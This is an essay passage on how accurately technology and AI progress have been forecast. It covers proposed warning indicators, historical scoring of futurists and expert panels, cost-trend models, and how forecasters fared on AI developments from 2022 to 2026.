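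Events since 2017 mostly support his point about agreement. He imagined sceptics pointing out, near the end, that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a sensible conversation. AI now does both, and in 2026 informed people publicly disagreed about whether the singularity had already begun. Advance signs can still be useful. A forecaster can revise a probability without waiting for everyone else to agree, and a government can decide in advance what it will do if a measurement passes a set level. Real fire alarms work similarly, since people learn what the bell means before there is a fire.

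### What to watch

Sarma and colleagues propose such triggers for AI. They think the leading indicator most relevant to a sudden gain in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. They think planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far away if AI substantially automates more than 50 percent of that research, or can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own.

One reason for a threshold of 50 percent is that an alarm set there would sound before most of the acceleration. If AI does half the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes at most twice as fast. At 90 percent it goes up to ten times as fast, and at 99 percent up to a hundred times. The length of the warning depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining work. If the share done by people halves every year, AI reaches 90 percent about two years and four months after it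 reaches 50 percent. If that share halves every three months, the gap is about seven months.

The percentage needs a definition first, because the share of code that AI writes can be far higher than the share of decisions it makes. The companies also hold the data, and Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to share it for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulators. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the companies agree on common measurements, perhaps with the government's help. METR's study of Anthropic shows that an outside group can get such data when a company consents. Without it, the public would be roughly as uninformed as it was about nuclear energy after 1940.

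To find out whether breaks give warning, researchers would have to register indicators before anyone knows the outcome. They would also have to state what level counts as an alarm, what event it predicts and by when. Sornette's group did something like this with financial bubbles in 2009, when it sealed its forecasts and opened them six months later. For technology, researchers would also need trends they hadn't chosen because they contained jumps, so that they could count false alarms.

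Testing a warning indicator would take a very large sample. AI Impacts found a clear jump of at least a century's progress about once per thousand years of each trend, so a thousand trends followed for twenty years would contain about 20 jumps. An indicator that gave a false alarm in 5 percent of years would produce about a thousand of them in that sample, so even if it caught every jump, only about one alarm in fifty would be correct.

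The automation of AI research has no such record, because no earlier technology did its own research. But several companies are automating their research at different speeds, and each could register in advance what it expects to follow. One might predict that within a year of passing 50 percent automation, its software efficiency on the same chips would double in two-thirds of the time it had taken before. A handful of such results couldn't establish a false-alarm rate, but a few clear misses would be a reason to stop relying on the indicator.

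## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Sudden breaks are too rare to provide much of a record, but people have published thousands of ordinary technology forecasts with dates attached. Researchers who counted how many came true got answers ranging from 14 percent to more than 80 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they counted.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts

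In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely before the century ended. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" at best to "What?" at worst. About 45 percent of the forecasts earned an average grade of "Okay" or better.

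*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that the judges were most impressed by the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers everywhere and satellite broadcasts to the home, and least impressed by the forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright suggests that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend.

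Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred forecasts to come true. He points to a second list of "less likely" innovations, for which they offered even odds, give or take a factor of five. That range includes probabilities up to 83 percent, so they must have considered the innovations on the main list more likely than that. If they gave each forecast on the main list a 90 percent probability and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every forecast 50 percent.

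Earlier forecasters did about as well. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that less than half of a large set of American predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. Specialists predicted their own fields no better than other people did. Predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This is a bad sign for singularity forecasts, which are mostly about effects. *Futurism's Track Record* includes a related warning that a successful prototype may never make commercial sense.

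### Why similar studies disagree

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report a much higher score. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87 and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65, the same pattern that Albright found.

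Kott and Perconti scored the forecasts generously, counting one as true if any technologically developed country had a working, tested system, even if no army had adopted it. They left out vague statements and dropped the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available". A few forecasts contradict each other. For example, one source said that electromagnetic guns would operate on aircraft and another said that they wouldn't be available on aircraft or on the ground, so one of the two was almost bound to be right. Kott and Perconti also acknowledge that they didn't count important technologies that nobody had forecast.

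Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied a stricter rule to a larger set of forecasts. Her team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, most of them reports from the 1960s to the 1980s by bodies such as the United Nations and NASA, and could check 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A ten-year forecast could be off by three years, and a thirty-year forecast by nine. Of the 435 forecasts, 152, or 35 percent, succeeded.

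| Subject | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | about 30% |
| Economy | 91 | 18% |

The success rate hardly changed with distance, from 34 percent at ten years to 36 percent beyond twenty. But the 30 percent rule allows a larger error for a longer forecast, so the result doesn't show that people forecast thirty years ahead as accurately as ten. An earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti summarise, used the same rule and found a steep decline, from about 38 percent for forecasts within ten years to 14 percent for longer ones.

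The rule also treats every forecast as a forecast of a date. A 1972 document predicted that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, and it passed 380 around 2005. The rule allows an error of more than eight years on a 28-year forecast, so this one would count as a success. Judging by date makes some sense for a quantity that rises steadily, but not for one that goes up and down, such as a growth rate.

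Mullins found that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than forecasts based on expert opinion. Forecasts based on numerical trends were right 48 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for expert forecasts. However, all 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, so the difference may be due to that report's questions. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*.

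Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for better evidence and concluded that we can't learn much from the historical record. Many forecasts are too vague to check. The 1964 report predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet fits that prediction if "wide access" means thousands of users, but not if it means a billion. Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were, so their calibration can't be checked. And there is usually no baseline, such as a poll of ordinary educated people at the time, for judging whether the questions were hard.

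### Forecasts with probabilities attached

One study avoids most of these problems, although only part of it concerns technology. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also gave probabilities that various borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last deadline had passed. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better.

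| Question | Years ahead | Stating the average rate every time | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The comparison column is a tough standard because it uses the rate at which changes actually happened, which nobody knew beforehand. Even so, the nuclear specialists' error at 25 years was half as large. On average, they gave the countries that went nuclear a 72 percent chance of doing so, and those that didn't a 9 percent chance. Specialists on borders did no better than other people.

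This is the best evidence that anyone can give useful probabilities for events 25 years ahead, but it is limited. The successful nuclear forecasts all concern India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they describe their questions as easy and the period of history as placid.

They also show how a single rare event could reverse the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5 percent chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the others gave 13 percent. There was no war, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if there had been one. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such events because it penalizes forecasters more heavily for giving a very low probability to something that then happens. Suppose one person gives a singularity a 1 percent chance, another gives it 10 percent,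 and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.81, which are not far apart. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so theirs are 4.6 and 2.3.

### Scoring Kurzweil and other futurists

Kurzweil's record matters more than most because people cite it as a reason to believe his date of 2045 for the singularity. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct (meaning a year or two late), 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as correct and claimed 86 percent accuracy.

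Other graders disagreed. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to assess 172 statements about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They judged about half of the statements true and half false. In 2020 another 34 volunteers assessed 105 statements about 2019 from the same book and judged more than half of them clearly false. In a 2022 review of a range of futurists, the programmer Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent.

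The scoring method explains only a little of this disagreement. By Kurzweil's own grades, 78 percent of his predictions were right if only the "entirely correct" ones count, and 98 percent if the partly correct ones count too. The larger disagreement is over what the predictions mean. Kurzweil had written that by 2009 computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He defended this by pointing to devices that people carried in shirt pockets and music players that they wore as pins, though a reader in 1999 would probably have imagined something else.

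Luu's figure is so low partly because he excluded predictions too vague to score, which are the easiest to call correct afterwards. Accuracy also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Twenty-year predictions from the same book did worse than ten-year ones, even though volunteers graded both. Armstrong thought being right about half the time was quite good for ten-year forecasts. That would be true if the predictions were bold, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how bold they were.

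Luu also scored other futurists, giving the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent, the designer Jacque Fresco 6 percent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 percent. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent. Caplan's forecasts were public bets, so he had to agree on exact terms with an opponent, and he mostly bet against dramatic change. His score therefore doesn't show that he would have done better than Kaku on Kaku's questions.

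The roboticist Rodney Brooks made his forecasts easier to grade by giving them dates. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, reaching as far as 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks (2019) promised to assess them every year without editing the originals. He grades the predictions himself, but anyone can check his verdicts against the original text.

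### Ninety-five predictions of AI

For their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to*, Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used a collection of 257 statements about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts gave much the same spread of dates, and then-current predictions looked much like those that had already failed.

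Armstrong and Sotala compared each predicted date with the predictor's life expectancy and found no evidence for the popular explanation that people choose such dates because they hope to live to see the event. The writer Kevin Kelly named this explanation the Maes-Garreau law, after the MIT computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had noticed in the 1990s that colleagues who expected to upload their minds into computers tended to expect it at around the age of 70. If the law were true, a 30-year-old should name a date about thirty years later than a 60-year-old does, but young and old predictors both tended to say the event was about twenty years away.

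People gave the answer "twenty years" in very different circumstances, so it is as poor a guide as Wilbur Wright's "fifty years" was for flight. AI Impacts later reworked the data and found that people working directly on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers did. This could be because they know more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

### Forecasting costs as a random walk

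The forecasting method with the best test behind it uses no experts at all. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, take the yearly cost of a technology and extend its average rate of decline. They work with y, the natural logarithm of the cost, because a steady percentage fall then becomes a steady step:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly step, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The random shock n has standard deviation K. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. Each shock is permanent, so a bad year raises the starting point for every later year.

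To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ average steps to today's value. If the forecaster estimated the drift from m past yearly changes, the expected squared error is roughly

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the shocks that will accumulate by the forecast date. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the drift from a limited record, which adds the same error for every year of the forecast. For a forecast 17 years ahead, the bracket is about 75 with five past changes, 26 with 33 and 17 with an unlimited record. More data helps a great deal at first, but can't remove the uncertainty about future shocks.

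Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. From each point in the past, they forecast up to 20 years ahead using only the five most recent yearly changes, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks tend to come in runs, with one good year following another. After they adjusted the formula for this, it described the errors well, though beyond about eleven years progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

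They use solar panels as an example. In 2013 a watt of capacity cost $0.82, and the price had been falling by about 10 percent a year (μ = −0.10). With K = 0.15 and 33 past changes as data, the adjusted formula gives the following forecasts, in 2013 dollars per watt.

| Year | Middle forecast | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.74 | 0.55 to 1.00 |
| 2018 | 0.50 | 0.20 to 1.25 |
| 2023 | 0.30 | 0.07 to 1.26 |
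| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.02 to 1.13 |

The forecast range for 2030 is very wide, with a 5 percent chance that panels would cost more than in 2013. By the end of 2024, Chinese exporters were selling panels for around 10 cents a watt, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 money, which is well below the middle forecast but inside the range. Someone who had planned around the middle forecast alone would have greatly overestimated the cost of solar power.

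The test favours the method because it leaves out technologies that a forecaster in the past couldn't have known to drop. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive.

### Why the method cannot announce a break

A random walk with drift can describe how far a technology might stray from its trend, but it always assumes that the past drift continues, so it cannot predict when the trend will change. Such changes did occur among the 53 technologies, and they partly explain the size of the forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond conclude that the changes are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

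The method is also slow to detect a break in trend that has already happened. Suppose the price of solar panels began to fall twice as fast, so that the true drift went from −0.10 to −0.20. Five years later, a forecaster averaging over the last 33 changes would estimate a drift of about −0.115. A forecaster using only the last five would estimate the new drift correctly, apart from noise, but would make much larger errors than the first whenever the trend was stable.

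Extrapolating from past costs also can't give sensible odds on a sudden break from the trend. A hundredfold fall in price within a year would be a shock about thirty times the usual size, and the model gives that almost no chance of happening. This result follows from the form of the model's equation, just as Roodman's tiny probability that no economic explosion ever comes follows from the form of his. The method also can't be applied to a technology that nobody has built yet, because there is no cost record to extend.

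### What the record supports

Forecasters do best when they extend a trend that has already been measured. When they have forecast the cost of an established technology up to 20 years ahead, their probabilities have been about right, though the ranges were wide. A good deal of evidence supports using this method to forecast the price of computing in 2040.

Whether a named technology will exist in 20 to 30 years is harder to predict. Between a third and three-quarters of such forecasts have come true, depending on the scoring rules. In both studies that compared fields, forecasts about computing and communication were the most accurate. Forecasts of a technology's effects have been less accurate, both in Wise's predictions and in the economic forecasts that Mullins checked. Kurzweil predicts a transformed civilisation from a trend in computing, so his conclusion is much less secure than the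 trend itself.

Political questions often have no trend to extend, and forecasting them even a year ahead can be hard. Open Philanthropy reports that in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament Tetlock helped to run, ordinary participants did about as well as chance a year before a question closed. Superforecasters did substantially better, and were roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. None of the studies tested whether anyone can forecast a sudden break decades ahead.

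Better records could settle some of this. Someone would have to store a simple extrapolation of the same quantity alongside each testable forecast. After twenty years, researchers could see whether the experts' forecasts were better than the extrapolations. They would also need to count the surprises that Kott and Perconti left out. When the forecasts come due, a panel could list the most important advances of the period and check how many anyone had predicted.

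Technology forecasts are seldom independent, because one advance in AI could determine the outcomes of dozens of them at once. A real test of their accuracy would therefore need many questions spread over several decades. A forecasting tournament in 2022 began collecting forecasts for such a test, including probabilities for dates as far off as 2100.

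## How well was the AI progress of 2022 to 2026 predicted?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. It recruited 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the rest mostly specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. They made forecasts on 172 questions, of which 38 had known answers by mid-2025, including several about AI.

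### Too slow on AI, too fast on clean energy

The table shows the probability that each group gave to the actual outcome on four AI questions, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score AI reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
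| Score AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all of them happening would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But better language models drove all four, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four. The experts gave the outcomes an average probability of 25 percent, and events with that probability are common. The superforecasters' average was 10 percent, which is a worse miss but doesn't prove bad judgement.

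Forecasters had already underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised it in 2021 to predict AI test scores for the next four years. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 7 percent to about 13 percent by June 2022, and to 52 percent by June 2025. The best score reached 50 percent in June 2022, just as the tournament was starting.

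The tournament's participants overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. So people don't always underestimate technological progress. The experts, who did better than the superforecasters on AI, did worse on climate technology, and over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

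Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than extending the trend. These rules are a good choice for most questions, though neither can predict a sudden change.

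The institute also hoped to use forecasters' short-range accuracy to learn whose long-range views to trust. The median expert had put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent and the median superforecaster at 1 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing Forecasting Existential Risks*. The correlations between short-range accuracy and long-range risk estimates were all close to zero, so they gave little reason to favor either view. However, participants differed so little in accuracy that the study could easily have missed a weak link.

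### How surveys moved, and what wording does to them

AI researchers' forecasts have moved in the same direction as the tournament's surprises. One recurring survey asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, 13 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording the question, with the same definition, can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as it moved in a year that included the arrival of ChatGPT. The shift is better evidence than either date, because the wording affects both surveys in much the same way.

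Wording can greatly change people's estimates of very small probabilities. When the institute surveyed the public alongside its tournament, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in X") put it about a million times lower than people who gave it as a percentage. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected specialists and superforecasters to be less affected, but nobody had tested this.

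The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers to a question about a commercial AI system that would beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected this to happen in 2050.

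It is easy to misread this as even odds of AGI by 2050. The date applies only to the 80 percent of cases in which AGI arrives this century, so the chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The experts also gave 2065 as the date by which 75 percent of those cases would have happened. Interpolating between the two dates puts even odds at about 2058. (Combining medians like this is only approximate.)

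The Forecasting Research Institute has itself made a mistake of this kind. Comments on its *Introducing LEAP* record that it revised its first report on the panel after readers pointed out a problem with one question. The question asked what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios, which is different from asking how likely each scenario is. For example, if everyone expects 30 percent of the panel to call progress rapid, the chance that most of the panel will do so may be close to zero.

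Long-range forecasts have changed much less than the short-range misses might suggest. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that 33 superforecasters in 2022 gave a median 25 percent chance of AGI by 2048. In 2026, the answers of the panel's superforecasters implied a chance of about 40 percent by 2047, though for a different definition. The panel also rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.9 to 8.1 and the superforecasters' from 7.5 to 7.9.

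AI kept reaching the panel's shorter-range forecasts early. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test had only 15 problems at the time, though, so a small improvement made a large difference to the score. GPT-5.2 solved five problems, and earlier models had solved three between them.

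A few months later, the panel forecast the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. The best model at the time could manage tasks of 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Forecasts one year ahead

People who followed AI closely did much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Most had limited experience in AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

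| Measure | Latest value when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
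| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with one clear miss on Cybench. But some respondents had a large advantage, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2 to 24 percent. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) points out that people who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was already below o3's score. The survey therefore shows that people could extend a trend once it included the jump, but they had not predicted the jump itself.

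The revenue forecast was too low partly because it started from an out-of-date figure. The true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Extending the trend from the correct figure would still have given a forecast far below the result, since even tripling it gives only $19.2 billion.

Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups' forecasts for 2025 were about equally accurate, so the short-range results, like those of the tournament, didn't favour either long-range view.

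### The odds on a famous theorem

The worst forecasting error of the period was in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Several groups had estimated the odds of a result like this.

| Who and when | Event | Forecast |
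|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | Median about 2054 |
| 17 users of the website Metaculus, on a question opened in October 2024 | AI working alone solves one, and a journal publishes the proof | Median December 2035 |
| 277 experts on the institute's panel, August to September 2025 | AI solves one or gives substantial help | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |

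The researchers' date, taken from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), was almost three decades too late. The other two are harder to judge. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof alone doesn't settle the question. Some panelists gave low odds because the prize rules impose a wait of at least two years after publication. Someone who saw a 30 percent chance of a solution by 2027, but thought only a third of such solutions would count in time, would also have answered 10 percent.

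Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began. At that rate of 4 percent a year, the chance of another solution between the survey and the end of 2027 was about 9 percent. Someone who expected AI to play some part in any solution, but not to speed up mathematics, would therefore have given a forecast close to the experts' 10 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises the panelists' reasons. Many of those who gave high odds cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, perhaps within a year and a half. It later emerged that the problem was Navier–Stokes. Panelists who gave low odds mostly ignored this or dismissed it as the kind of thing companies say. One of them quoted the president of the Clay Institute,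 which awards the prizes, who thought AI was very far from saying anything serious about such problems.

The remark from DeepMind proved more accurate. It was right about the problem and only a couple of months off on the date, although a different company solved it first. An outsider in 2025 could reasonably have doubted the remark, since executives benefit from sounding optimistic and it came without evidence.

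### Todd's scorecard

Optimistic executives also do well in Benjamin Todd's scoring of forecasts over the eighteen months to October 2026. Todd, who writes about AI, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. If these leaders expected something within six months, a forecast of six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

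Todd included his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, an estimate he now calls woefully off. He made five formal forecasts. Three of the outcomes fell within the ranges he gave, and the other two forecasts were much too slow.

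He traces his errors to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread how test scores rise. On an S-curve, a rise from 2 to 4 percent roughly doubles the odds of success, and the same improvement in odds later takes the score from 10 percent to roughly 20, not to 12.

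Todd's scorecard is useful but informal. He chose which forecasts to include after the fact, and anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will score well over eighteen months of unusually fast progress. The same people might have scored badly over a slow period. Sceptics also deserve credit for predicting that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, a forecast Todd mentions more briefly. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected this too.

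### The change of pace in 2026

A forecast that extends a trend depends on how much of the past it uses. METR's first report on time horizons, in March 2025, estimated that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but closer to every four months since the start of 2024. The best model then had a time horizon of about an hour. Twenty months of growth from there would give about 7 hours at the slower rate and 32 hours at the faster one.

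On 20 November 2026 METR published "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", which put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The tasks are new and harder, so the comparison is rough, but the faster trend was clearly the more accurate forecast. But that trend was based on little more than a year of data, and it would have been less accurate than the slower one if progress had slowed to its usual rate.

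Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any further training, changed more abruptly. OpenAI published its record of this loss in "Perplexity and Intelligence" in November 2026. METR used the data in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual formulas relating loss to computing power would have suggested a slowdown.

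METR's study of Anthropic found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which surprised even people who study AI progress professionally. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Thezvi says he changed his own views only slightly, because the companies had been describing such a speed-up for months. About six weeks before the study, the documentation for one Anthropic model had already included an estimate of at least 1.5.

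A few people expected something like the change of pace, but it is hard to find anyone who predicted both its size and its timing. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, came closest, describing AI speeding up AI research by roughly this much. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the real speed-up came about five months earlier than in the scenario.

### Evidence that outsiders could not see

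Outside forecasters had worse data than the companies they were forecasting. thezvi explains that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The acceleration became clear only when METR added models that Anthropic had not released.

The public still can't check much of the evidence that most influenced METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted it. METR saw no bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further, but the analysis behind this finding was among the material Anthropic removed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted material was proprietary and could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was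 hard to tell exactly how much.

Mother Jones quotes one sceptic who thought the report was missing too much, and others have doubted whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, finds the results alarming, but like the sceptics she wants far more concrete evidence.

Secrecy may explain some of the disagreement about how fast AI is improving. Naam, who argues that AI's real-world abilities lag far behind the benchmark trends, relied on data from inside OpenAI and Google. He used little or nothing from Anthropic because it had not released similar data. METR had deep access to Anthropic and measured its progress mainly on well-specified tests. Both findings could be true, because they concern different companies and different kinds of work, and nobody outside the companies has the data to compare them properly.

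Other figures come from the companies' employees. *AI 2027*'s forecasters rely partly on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that estimates from Anthropic staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. A METR study of programmers found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anyone extrapolating coding uplift therefore has to choose a starting value between about 1 and 4.

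### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has publicly revised its forecasts more often than almost anyone else. The table shows these revisions over nineteen months.

| Date | Forecast or assessment |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AI to automate coding, with superintelligence later that year |
| December 2025 | A new model puts automated coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034 |
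| February 2026 | Progress is at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, and AGI is likely between 2029 and 2032 |
| August 2026 | Progress is at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace |
| 10 November 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the group has changed both its method and the milestones it emphasises. The first revision was also smaller than it looked, because 2027 was the most likely single year in April 2025 but the forecasters' medians were already later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, made this point when he moved his own forecast to around 2030, in a post quoted in The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. The February figures come from Observer (2026).

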